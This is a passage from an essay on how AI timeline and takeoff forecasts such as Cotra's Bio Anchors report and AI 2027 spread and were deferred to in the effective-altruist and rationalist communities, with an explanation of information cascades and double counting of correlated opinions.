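Cotra tried to stop people from sharing her forecast without its caveats. At the top of the report she wrote that it was a work in progress and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She asked readers not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its main charts on Facebook or Twitter.

Holden Karnofsky brought it to a wider audience. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, he called it the forecast he found most informative, though he saw its complexity and many uncertain estimates as drawbacks. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), he described the method as "the biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about timelines. The wording implies that Karnofsky, a co-founder of the organization that asked for the report, was partly deferring to people he trusted, though he didn't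 say how much. A reader who averages his view with theirs will count some opinions twice.

Many readers probably learned about the forecast from a summary, since the original runs to 169 pages. The editors of a LessWrong anthology printed Alexander's *Biological Anchors* as a shorter replacement for both Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's critique of it. Alexander explains the method well and gives the 10%, 50% and 80% dates, but his list of Cotra's weights adds up to only 90% because it omits the 10% chance that none of the anchors is high enough.

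People who later referred to the forecast often also left out its definition of transformative AI. Yudkowsky's 2025 post describes the forecast as a median of thirty years to AGI (artificial general intelligence), and Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes it as a timeline centred on the 2050s, which he says no longer seems plausible. Matthew Barnett objected to Yudkowsky that Cotra was forecasting something more specific. Her transformative AI has to be capable of raising world economic growth roughly tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, so her median is not an estimate of when AI will first be able to do most office work.

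Kokotajlo, by contrast, deferred to Cotra only on how to set up the problem. He recommended her report as the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines, and argued that everyone should derive their timelines from some variation on her model. But he put in his own numbers and reached a median twenty years earlier than hers. This seems healthier than copying her median, because anyone who disagrees with him can find out which parameter they disagree about.

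Forecasts from elsewhere seemed to confirm Cotra's. The median on the forecasting site Metaculus was also 2052, but Alexander points out that the forecasters could have read her report. A survey of 352 AI experts, with a median of 2062 for AI that outperforms humans at every task, is better evidence because it came before her report. Open Philanthropy itself had also published a forecast that gave only a 20% chance of such AI by 2100, based on little more than how long researchers had been trying to build it. Cotra's forecast became more influential, and respondents to a later survey named her more often than anyone else as someone they deferred to on timelines.

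Davidson's report spread through the same small community. GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* records a March 2023 presentation hosted by Ben Garfinkel. Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* passed on the three-year figure to his readers, though the model's website, in *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, gives a median of 3.6 years. A reviewer on LessWrong, quoted above Davidson's post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, called the model "still (unfortunately) the world's best model of AGI takeoff". If so, newcomers had little else to consult. Davidson's acknowledgements thank Karnofsky, Christiano, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Yudkowsky, among others, for feedback. If any of them later agreed with the report, that agreement is not fully independent, though Yudkowsky's inclusion shows that people who gave feedback didn't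 necessarily agree with it.

### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky attacked Bio Anchors in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay in the form of imaginary conversations. One is with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used an estimate of the brain's computing power to predict strong AI by about 2010. Yudkowsky's main objection was that brains and AI projects use computation so differently that the amount one uses is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive as soon as computers can draw 20 watts.

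Yudkowsky also thought the care put into the report made it seem more authoritative than its inputs justified. His imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy boasts of a "Very Serious report" that the leadership takes "Very Seriously". In another conversation, Yudkowsky tells someone who has estimated the computation done by evolution that he doesn't care how painstaking the work was, because the number is irrelevant. He suspected that the adjustable parameters had let the researchers arrive at a socially comfortable answer. Cotra's median in 2020 was about 2050, which fits the writer Charles Platt's half-joking rule that people always predict strong AI is thirty years away.

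Karnofsky replied that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions Cotra didn't make. Yudkowsky had written as if her forecast required developers to build transformative AI with 2020 methods, but she had explicitly considered other routes. If one expensive route becomes affordable by a certain year, someone may well have taken it by then, or found a cheaper one. Karnofsky had already defended the method this way in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, as a soft upper limit on how long AI will take.

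Cotra's text supports Karnofsky on this point, but it doesn't fully support his reading of the forecast as a limit. In a passage he quotes, she recommended treating her probabilities as "a rough central estimate". She thought the argument about cheaper routes suggested they were too low, but other considerations suggested they were too high. So people who repeated 2050 as Open Philanthropy's best guess had a basis for calling it that, though they left out the uncertainty.

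The limit also holds only if the expensive route would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to the existing design would probably work, given enough computation and decades of further innovation. The length of the report does not settle this disagreement about AI.

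Karnofsky answered the comparison with electricity by saying he would take a forecast from power use seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power, and reached insect-like abilities at about the power consumption of an insect. He thought computation roughly passed similar tests. A commenter objected that anyone who uses evolution to predict human research has to show that the two search for solutions in similar ways. Karnofsky conceded that the comparisons weren't tight and that the argument relied on shared intuitions.

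Karnofsky was less troubled by Platt's rule. His own median was forty years away, and he knew several people who had read the same report and arrived at fifteen years or less. A commenter fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it predicted a wait of more than thirty years, though it matched Platt's rule better once the commenter excluded forecasts beyond 2100. Karnofsky added that if transformative AI arrived around 2060, as he expected, Moravec's 1988 guess would look impressive for such an early forecast.

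Karnofsky answered the charge about authority by pointing out that Open Philanthropy had announced the report on LessWrong as a draft for comment, left it as a set of Google documents, and never promoted it as "a fancy report". This is all easy to check, but a document can carry authority without promotion if a very large funder asked for it and one of the funder's co-founders calls it his biggest input. Karnofsky also told readers who expected AI sooner for unrelated reasons that Bio Anchors gave them no positive argument to change their minds. It was most useful to people who started out thinking AI was nowhere close.

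### The dispute of December 2025

Four years later, Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, made a broader accusation, though it didn't concern takeoff speed. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists, particularly those at Oxford, had held badly derived beliefs about timelines and the chance of catastrophe. He said that these beliefs had controlled funding and that their holders had promoted them "at the expense of saner beliefs".

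Yudkowsky's examples were Bio Anchors and Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which put the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of several steps, a method Yudkowsky thinks tends to give answers that are too low. (Six steps at 60% each come to less than 5%.) Both reports are public, but for the claim about control over funding, Yudkowsky relied on his memory of conversations. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him that the two reports represented the view that would decide MIRI's chances of a grant. He acknowledged that he was an outsider and asked people who knew better to correct him. But he would accept only evidence that, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people with shorter timelines or higher estimates of risk had real power over money or publicity.

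Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that if anyone had to ascribe beliefs to the whole organization around 2020, a median of thirty years and a 10% chance of ruin would be reasonable. But he didn't remember Open Philanthropy trying to promote those beliefs, and thought it had published the reports to advance the discussion. Owen Cotton-Barratt remembered the reports similarly, as "earnest attempts" by staff to work out what was true and let others respond. He granted that their working for a big funder confused matters a little, but thought it mattered more that someone did the work at all. Yudkowsky replied that he had never doubted their earnestness, but thought they had failed to see how hard it is to keep one's beliefs from drifting towards what funders and friends like to hear.

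Shah recalled a conversation that is some evidence against such drift. While working at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, he asked an Open Philanthropy employee what they believed about some question. The employee refused to tell him because they didn't want grantees to adapt to their beliefs. This is his memory of a single conversation, and it doesn't show whether the precaution worked. Applicants could also read the reports once they were public.

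Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, wrote that staff disagreed, and that many thought the risk was above 10% and the median below thirty years. Many also thought their money could do more good if AI came soon, so they favoured grants that would help in that case. He estimated that these grants made up most of the AI safety funding. A person can expect AI in 2050 and still spend mainly on preparing for it to come in 2035.

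Shlegeris supported this with a 2016 post in which Karnofsky wrote that he saw a better than 10% chance of such AI within twenty years, and that Open Philanthropy would otherwise have given the cause a lower priority. The post is good evidence because it is public and predates the dispute by nine years. But it explains only why Open Philanthropy spent so much on AI safety and doesn't show how it chose between grants. Shlegeris acknowledged that he had backed up only some of his claims. Neither he nor Yudkowsky sorted the grants made before ChatGPT by the timelines that would justify them, which would have been the most direct test.

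Yudkowsky wasn't persuaded. He had said in advance that conceding a 10% chance of AGI by 2036 would not excuse anyone, and compared it to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10% chance of sinking within a week. Other commenters thought he was treating a median as a point forecast. One noted that Cotra hadn't claimed much confidence in her model, had mentioned advisers with shorter timelines, and had shortened her own considerably two years later. The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Cotra's probabilities were public, so it is unfair to judge her as if she had predicted only 2050. But Yudkowsky was asking which beliefs had determined Open Philanthropy's spending and publicity, and the full distribution doesn't answer that.

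Yudkowsky also argued that Open Philanthropy tended to attract outside opinions that suited it. His example was that hired "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, had given AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. In the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a commenter looked up what he took to be the forecast in question and found that the chance was at least 5%. He added that the same forecasters had expected the largest training runs to cost $35 million in 2024, whereas Cotra had predicted $1 billion for 2025. If they had wanted to please Open Philanthropy, they would have predicted faster progress. Yudkowsky suggested that the organization may have signalled that it welcomed disagreement only towards longer timelines. That is possible, but he would presumably also have suspected forecasters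 who agreed with Cotra, so it is hard to see what result could have counted against his theory.

Davidson's report came up because it suggests shorter timelines. It appeared in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT, so a cynic could say that Open Philanthropy had waited until such views were respectable. One of the engineers who built the model replied that Davidson had the basic argument in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and an almost final report well before ChatGPT. Shah found the cynical story implausible because a slow bureaucracy could hardly have changed its strategy and finished a report in two months. Publishing a dated copy of the spreadsheet would settle the matter.

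Toby Ord supplied the best record in the dispute. In 2017, he had asked staff at Bostrom's institute in Oxford (though not Bostrom himself) to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The sample was small, but Ord was reading from curves they had drawn at the time, and the group's middle estimate was seventeen years away, not thirty. William MacAskill, a philosopher whom Yudkowsky had offered as an example of the Oxford view, said that he had been wrong about timelines but that his views did not represent the others'.

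These replies deal mainly with how Open Philanthropy spent its money rather than how its reports affected readers. Shah believed that some communities had deferred to Open Philanthropy a great deal, more because they respected its people as thinkers than because it had money. He saw just as much deference to Yudkowsky among rationalists, and thought that both groups underestimated how much they deferred.

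Two recollections suggest that readers who deferred to people around Open Philanthropy may not have adopted what those people believed. MacAskill had the impression that the group generally had shorter timelines than Cotra's report. Another commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the organization took short timelines seriously but refused to say so publicly, because they feared drawing people into AI who would ignore the risks. He could not name the speakers, so nobody can check his account. If both memories are accurate, a newcomer who adopted the published date of 2050 out of respect for this group chose a date that many of its members thought was too late.

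## How information cascades work and whether takeoff views show one

If many people around Open Philanthropy privately expected AI sooner than the published date, newcomers who repeated that date were copying a public position without the private evidence behind it. Economists have shown that such copying can mislead a whole group even when everyone in it reasons well. Abhijit Banerjee published one model of it in 1992, and Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published another that year in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

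### When it is rational to ignore your own evidence

Suppose people decide one at a time and in public whether to plan for a fast takeoff or a slow one. At the start, both are equally likely. Each person has one private piece of evidence, which points the right way 70% of the time. They can see what everyone before them chose, but not why. Anyone who still considers both equally likely after weighing the evidence tosses a coin.

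*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of later work on the model, calls the first three people Ann, Bob and Carol. Ann has only her own evidence, so she follows it. If she plans for a fast takeoff, Bob can tell that her evidence pointed to one. He makes the same choice if his own evidence agrees, but if it points to a slow takeoff, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses the coin.

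Suppose Carol sees that Ann and Bob have both planned for a fast takeoff. If takeoff really will be fast, the chance of those two choices is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595. If it will be slow, the chance is 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195. So before Carol looks at her own evidence, the odds are about 3 to 1 in favour of a fast takeoff. Evidence for a slow takeoff would multiply those odds by 3/7, leaving them at about 1.3 to 1, or a 57% chance of a fast takeoff. She should therefore plan for a fast takeoff whichever way her evidence points.

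The fourth person learns nothing from Carol's choice, because she would have made it whatever her own evidence was. He is therefore in the same position she was in, and so is everyone after him. If Ann and Bob had made opposite choices, Carol would have known that their evidence cancelled out, and she would have been in Ann's position.

| People who have chosen | Right cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
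|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | 0.04% |

If each person's evidence is right with probability p, the group eventually ends in a wrong cascade with probability (1 − p)(2 − p) / [2(1 − p + p²)], which is about 25% for p = 0.7. Someone with nobody to copy would be wrong 30% of the time, so copying helps a little. But the thousandth person is hardly more likely to be right than the third. If eleven people had voted independently, each using only their own evidence, the majority would have been wrong only about 8% of the time.

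The chance of a wrong cascade is 25% partly because undecided people toss a coin. If they followed their own evidence instead, two matching choices would always reveal two matching pieces of evidence, and the chance would fall to about 16%. Overconfidence can help for the same reason. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case in which Bob overrates his own judgement, so he follows his own evidence instead of tossing a coin, and everyone after him learns more from his choice.

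A first speaker with slightly better evidence than everyone else can make the group less accurate. If Ann speaks first and is right 71% of the time, while the others are right 70% of the time, Bob follows her even when his own evidence conflicts with her choice, because hers is a little stronger. Everyone else does the same, so the whole group is wrong whenever Ann is, 29% of the time. If Ann were right only 69% of the time, Bob would go by his own evidence, and the group would end up wrong about 20% of the time. Bikhchandani and colleagues call people who are followed for their slightly better evidence "fashion leaders". The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, are said to have voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following their elders.

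Cascades are also easy to break. Suppose a thousand people have followed Ann and Bob, and someone then publishes one piece of evidence for a slow takeoff, no stronger than each person's private evidence. The odds of a fast takeoff drop from 3:1 to 1.3:1, and the next person's own evidence decides her choice again. The thousand people who followed didn't affect the odds because only the first two choices contained any information. A New Mexico village may be a real case. Growers there adopted a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. Adoption rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later after the villagers decided that it tasted worse.

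### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the best-known test of the model in 1997. They put students in groups of six and threw a die to choose between two urns. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held one "a" and two "b" balls. Each student in turn saw one ball from the chosen urn, kept it secret, and announced a guess about which urn had been chosen. A correct guess earned $2. One ball pointed to the right urn two times in three, so it was slightly weaker evidence than Ann's.

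In 56 rounds of this version, the early guesses were lopsided enough for a cascade to begin, and one did in 41 of them. Some of these cascades started from misleading draws, and later students guessed the wrong urn even when their own draws favored the right one. Several other teams have since produced cascades in the laboratory. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals.

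But people may not be following the model's reasoning. Huck and Oechssler (1999) tested this in *Informational cascades in the laboratory* and found little sign that their subjects updated rationally. The simple rule "follow your own signal" explained the choices much better. Only people whose ball disagrees with the earlier guesses reveal which rule they use, because everyone else would announce the same urn under either rule. If forum users are like these subjects, they give up their own impressions less readily than the model predicts, which fits Stefan Schubert's view that people by default overrate their own beliefs.

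In another experiment, researchers set up several separate online music markets that offered the same songs and let people see what earlier visitors had downloaded. The songs' popularity rankings in one market correlated only weakly with their rankings in another, so which songs became hits depended a good deal on which visitors happened to come first. It is hard to know how much of Yudkowsky's early influence on takeoff views was luck of this kind, because nobody can observe how those views would have developed if Hanson had been the more famous blogger in 2008.

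### What changes when people publish numbers and reasons

People who discuss takeoff on forums often give a probability, and sometimes several thousand words of argument, rather than just saying "fast" or "slow". In the model, this makes a great difference because Carol's evidence can reach the group even when it doesn't change which outcome she thinks is more likely. If she says "57%", the next person knows that her evidence pointed to a slow takeoff, since she would have said "88%" otherwise. If everyone gives a probability and understands what the numbers mean, the group gets closer and closer to the truth.

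Banerjee's model is an exception. People in it can choose any point on a scale but are paid only if they choose exactly the right one, so they do better to copy someone who might be exactly right than to choose a point slightly to one side. Forecasters seldom face this incentive, because a date or probability that is nearly right is worth almost as much as one that is exactly right.

Many decisions that depend on takeoff views are still yes-or-no choices, such as whether to take a job or make a grant. An observer sees the choice but not the probability behind it, which might be only 57%. Labels such as "short" and "long" also hide people's estimates. In an online exchange about timelines, a critic objected to Kokotajlo calling a wait of twenty years or more "long", because the word suggested a consensus that nobody had shown to exist. Kokotajlo replied that "short" had the same problem and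 proposed that everyone use numbers instead, and the critic agreed.

So a strict cascade should be rare among people who publish detailed views. They can still go wrong by counting one opinion several times.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Eyster and Rabin (2010) modeled a group in which everyone says exactly what they believe, but nobody takes into account that earlier speakers listened to each other. The second person combines the first person's view with her own evidence. The third hears both and treats their views as independent, so he counts the first person's evidence twice. The fourth counts it once from the first speaker, once from the second and twice from the third, four times in all. The count doubles with each further speaker, so the tenth person counts the first person's evidence 256 times.

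If the first few people happen to have misleading evidence, the group can become certain of something false, even though its members together have more than enough evidence to work out the truth. This happened in 11% of the simulations of Eyster and Rabin's main example, where it would never happen to people who reasoned properly. Eyster and Rabin also looked at three people who take turns forever and receive a new private signal each time. Any one of them would eventually learn the truth alone, but by listening to the other two they can all become convinced of a falsehood. A small group of friends who have argued about takeoff for fifteen years is in a fairly similar position.

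People in a strict cascade should be unsure of themselves. In the example with Carol, they are between 57% and 88% confident, however many people chose before them. If a hundred people go into one restaurant, an observer who understands cascades learns little more than from the first couple of customers, while one who double counts treats them as a hundred separate recommendations. A community that is both very confident and often wrong is therefore more likely to be double counting, or making some other mistake, than to be in a rational cascade.

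These results are compatible with Huck and Oechssler's finding that people trust their own signals. A person can give other people too little weight overall and still give far too much of it to whoever spoke first. Eyster and Rabin think the second error matters more in the long run. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) write that imitation makes the information in a group's behaviour "massively redundant", and that it seems unrealistic to expect people to discount the redundancy fully.

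A simple formula gives the size of the redundancy. Suppose n people each make an estimate, their errors all have the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of their estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. An average of m fully independent estimates would have variance σ² / m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

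| Correlation between errors | 10 people are worth | 100 people are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a hundred people's opinions are equivalent to about three independent ones, and the last ninety together add roughly half of one. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derived the same expression for experts who give probabilities and showed that the benefit of adding experts cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number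 of independent ones.

The correlation between experts' errors also affects how a listener should combine their estimates. Suppose two well-calibrated experts start from even odds on a fast takeoff, and after looking at some evidence one arrives at 70% and the other at 80%. If their errors are independent, the odds multiply (7:3 × 4:1 = 28:3), and the listener should put the probability at about 90%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.95, Kahn's formula gives about 76%, close to a plain average. A listener who wrongly treats the errors as independent will be far too confident, and with twenty such experts she would be practically certain.

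Nobody knows ρ for takeoff forecasts, because it is the correlation between people's errors, and nobody can measure those errors until the outcome is known. The 0.3 is only an illustration. The formula also assumes that everyone is equally accurate and that every pair of people has the same correlation, whereas real groups have clusters. If half of a hundred people copy one source exactly and the other half copy an unrelated source, their forecasts contain only as much information as two independent ones. Correlated errors also don't prove that anybody deferred. Two forecasters who have never met will make similar mistakes if they both rely on the same misleading chart of hardware prices.

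### Whose timelines people follow

Sam Clarke warned in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (October 2022) that something like this was happening with timelines. It had become fashionable to ask people for theirs, but he suspected that few who answered had worked out their own view. People might be learning from each other's numbers as though they were independent impressions, when all the knowledge came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". Clarke worried that people would become overconfident, and that the community would consider the question more or less settled because its members kept hearing the same views.

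Clarke gave the figure of ten as an example and presented the whole idea as a suspicion. In one of the replies, Evan Gaensbauer described an actual case from memory. He wrote that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon reach a certain threshold (he had forgotten which). When he asked why, they said that many smart people they trusted were saying so. He talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind.

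About a year later, Hassabis turned out to be right. The dozen people were right to listen to him, and Gaensbauer would have done well to believe them. But their agreement was hardly stronger evidence than Hassabis's prediction alone. If Gaensbauer had become more confident with each person who repeated it, he would have been double counting, even though the prediction came true. He also complained that almost nobody could or would explain their reasoning. Hassabis presumably had reasons, but they were lost as other people repeated his prediction.

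Asking for reasons doesn't always prevent deference. In another reply to Clarke, Emrik pointed out that someone who hears "AI is N years away because of XYZ" may think they are responding to XYZ when they are really responding to the person. The listener often can't judge the technical point, and has probably heard only the arguments that the speaker found convincing. Emrik recalled reading Yudkowsky's essays in 2014 and 2015 and feeling that the case for dangerous AI made sense, but mostly deferring to Yudkowsky because he was clearly smarter. This example concerns risk more than takeoff speed, but the essays' readers could easily have absorbed Yudkowsky's takeoff views in the same way, and most would later have said that they had been persuaded.

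A third commenter, Geoffrey Miller, described what he called anti-deference. People in AI safety may reject a view because of who holds it. One example is the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who doubts that deep learning can produce general intelligence. Some might even respond to his scepticism by expecting AI sooner. They may also ignore fields that have little contact with their own, such as the history of technology. Both habits would tend to make their errors more correlated, because they exclude the people most likely to make different mistakes.

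Clarke also surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong in October 2022, asking whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines (Clarke 2023, *Deference on AI timelines*). Respondents could name themselves, which meant they relied on their own independent impression.

Ajeya Cotra and "myself" were mentioned most, each at least twice as often as anybody else. Next came Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Clarke also scored the answers by giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, which changed a few rankings but not the overall pattern.

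Apart from the respondents themselves, five people stood out. Clarke thought some of them had highly correlated views, so he also sorted the answers into three groups: an Open Philanthropy cluster of Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and Bio Anchors, a second cluster of Yudkowsky and MIRI, and Kokotajlo on his own. He acknowledged that other groupings were possible. Even three groups may overstate the number of separate sources, because Kokotajlo had put his own numbers into Cotra's model. If her way of setting up the problem was wrong, his forecast would have been less reliable too.

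Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often were themselves deferring to people in the main clusters, which would mean there was more deference than the survey picked up. But he was surprised by how many different people the respondents named. They also gave Metaculus and the big surveys of AI experts less weight than he had expected. A commenter noted that the research group Epoch, which chose its sources deliberately, gave more weight to Metaculus and a team of forecasters called Samotsvety, and less to Cotra, than the respondents did.

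The survey results fit Clarke's warning fairly well but can't confirm it. Anyone who saw the announcement could respond, and people with opinions about deference were probably more eager to. Respondents gave only a ranking, so the results don't distinguish someone who gave Cotra 90% of the weight from someone who gave her 35%. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much work makes a borrowed view their own. After an afternoon with Cotra's spreadsheet, one person might have reported an independent impression while another still called it deference.

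Pride is another problem with the survey. Clarke suggested that people with their own views may have been more willing to respond because it is "cool" to have them. A commenter thought the survey might show whom people claim to defer to rather than whom they actually defer to. Anonymity wouldn't fix this, because people may not like admitting even to themselves that they have no view of their own. One respondent later wondered whether the independent view they thought they had reported came partly from spending time around people who all listened to the same few forecasters. The high score for "myself" is therefore weak evidence against widespread deference.

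Another commenter on Clarke's original post proposed a better measurement. Researchers would ask people for their probability of some claim, show them someone else's, and ask again. They could then compare how far people moved with how far they should have moved. They could also easily vary whether the second opinion came with a warning that its source had already been counted.

Clarke asked only about timelines, and the answers might have been different for takeoff speed. Cotra's report contains little about takeoff, and Davidson's report on it came out three months after the survey closed. The better evidence on takeoff is that confidence in a sudden jump fell after Christiano's 2018 essay. A cascade can break when people who had quietly doubted the prevailing view see one respectable dissenter and go back to their own judgement. But Christiano's arguments, or the progress of deep learning,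 could also have changed the minds of people who had never deferred to anybody.

The takeoff debate doesn't look much like a strict cascade, in which everyone after the first few people makes the same choice. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about takeoff in public from the beginning. Double counting, where people treat opinions that share a source as independent evidence, is more plausible because it doesn't require everyone to agree. It can leave two camps that are each overconfident.

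### Did deference make timelines longer?

People usually bring up information cascades to explain why others are too worried about AI, but Kokotajlo argued that cascades were one of the main reasons timelines were as long as they were, at least in his own community. Part of his evidence was a poll attached to Kokotajlo (2021), *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*.

In that post Kokotajlo imagined that a "Compute Fairy" had made every computer a trillion times faster in 2016. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten, so twelve OOMs are a factor of a trillion.) DeepMind and OpenAI could then have used about 10^35 FLOP on a single AI. He asked how likely it was that somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020. He wanted to isolate his main disagreement with Cotra, whose distribution implied an answer of about 50%. He calculated that anyone who answered 80% should have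 a median date about ten years earlier than hers.

His own answer was 90%. Going only by his inside view, or independent impression, he would have said 99%, because he couldn't think of any remotely plausible way for all five of the projects he described to fail. He called 99% "obviously overconfident" and lowered it out of humility and respect for other people's judgement. He then asked readers for their inside views, leaving out considerations such as disagreement with their peers. He later said that he had also asked for their all-things-considered views, and that the inside views implied notably shorter timelines.

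Kokotajlo rightly called this weak evidence. The readers had just finished a long and vivid argument for a high number, which could have temporarily raised their inside views without changing what they believed on reflection. The people most interested in the post may also have already had unusually short timelines. People with unusual views generally move towards everyone else's when they take other opinions into account, and they should do so even if nobody in the wider group is double counting.

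If the respondents had only averaged one another's views, weighting everyone equally, the group average would not have changed. It moved later, so they must have given extra weight to particular people with longer timelines, either inside or outside the group. Cotra, whose median was around 2050, is an obvious candidate, but the poll didn't ask whom they deferred to, so this is a guess.

Kokotajlo also argued that public discussion was biased. He said people who expected AI within fifteen years often kept quiet about it, or were vague about their reasons, for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, and that the public thought short timelines were crazier than long ones. If he was right, anyone trying to defer to the whole field would have heard mainly from its more cautious members and settled on a date that was too late. That would be a biased sample rather than a cascade, though the two could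 easily reinforce each other. His account also fits the recollection that speakers close to Open Philanthropy kept their short timelines private at the 2018 talk.

A more recent example comes from the replies to Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, an essay arguing that everyone should spread their forecasts over a wide range of dates. One commenter gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50% within five. They said these numbers were close to their non-deferring view, which they usually gave in public "to avoid deference cascades". Deferring to others would make their distribution a bit wider and their median later, but it would also make very short timelines look more likely. The commenter admitted that the effect of deference was hard to separate out after so many conversations with other forecasters.

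### *AI 2027* as a new source

Clarke's survey is four years old, and people have since found new forecasts to defer to. The most prominent is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might go from automating programming to superintelligence within 2027. Someone who adopts the scenario as a forecast accepts both a short timeline and a fast takeoff, though the arguments for the two are largely separate.

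The scenario reached far more people than a forum post normally does. It had its own website with animated charts, Scott Alexander was one of its writers, and someone made a YouTube video about it. In one online discussion, a reader had been hearing mainly about the next few years. A better-connected user told him that most people the user knew with reasonably short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 most likely. The reader said he hadn't known that. He had picked up a view from the most visible members of the field that most of its other members apparently didn't hold.

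MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) appeared within days of the scenario and shows how quickly agreement can accumulate. The writer said the forecast matched his own best guess, though he put the loss of human control a year later. It also seemed close to the views of the leaders of the top AI companies and to forecasts on the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, which peaked around 2027 and had a median of 2031. He cautioned that the comparison with the two sites was "apples-to-oranges", since they were forecasting AGI and *AI 2027* forecast superhuman programmers.

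The four or five sources that seem to confirm the date are not fully independent. Forecasters on both sites read what MIRI, Kokotajlo and the companies publish, and they can see each other's forecasts. Drafts of *AI 2027* also circulated in the field for some time before publication. The sources' agreement is still some evidence for the date, because some of these people would probably have objected if they had thought it absurd. But it may be weak evidence. As the table above shows, even at a correlation of 0.3, five sources count as fewer than two and a half independent ones.

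A reader who trusts the scenario's 2027 date because several forecasters signed it makes the same mistake, since they are mostly trusting Kokotajlo. In the replies to Ord's essay, one co-author explained that they chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and they meant the scenario to represent his view instead of a mixture of everyone's. The others thought 2027 plausible enough and had few strong disagreements with him, but another commenter recalled that one of them, Eli Lifland, had a median of 2031 at the time.

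According to the co-author, Kokotajlo also changed his median, to 2028, when the draft was nearly finished, and they kept 2027 because rewriting the draft would have been so much work.

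## The 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's track record

Yudkowsky was one of the five people whom respondents to Clarke's October 2022 survey named most often as sources for their timelines. Four months earlier, users of the same two forums had argued about whether his past forecasts justified this kind of influence. They argued mostly about his estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone, and discussed takeoff speed because that estimate partly depended on it.

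### April to June 2022

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but most of the essay was serious. He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem (how to make a very capable AI do what its makers want) and should aim to die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. People who think the chance is close to zero therefore still have something to work for. Much of the essay warns against wishful thinking, such as assuming that a plan will work because everyone is doomed otherwise.

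In May, a forecaster who posts as Jotto criticized Yudkowsky in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Sempere (2022) listed the post first among that month's highlights in *Forecasting Newsletter*. Jotto compared Yudkowsky to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, never says when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto argued that to earn credit, forecasters have to record their predictions in advance, word them so that everybody can agree on what happened, attach probabilities, and make enough of them to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus users for being slow to shorten their AI timelines, but he hadn't published a forecast of his own that anyone could score against theirs. He had said that he thought naming particular years was harmful, and that he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions.

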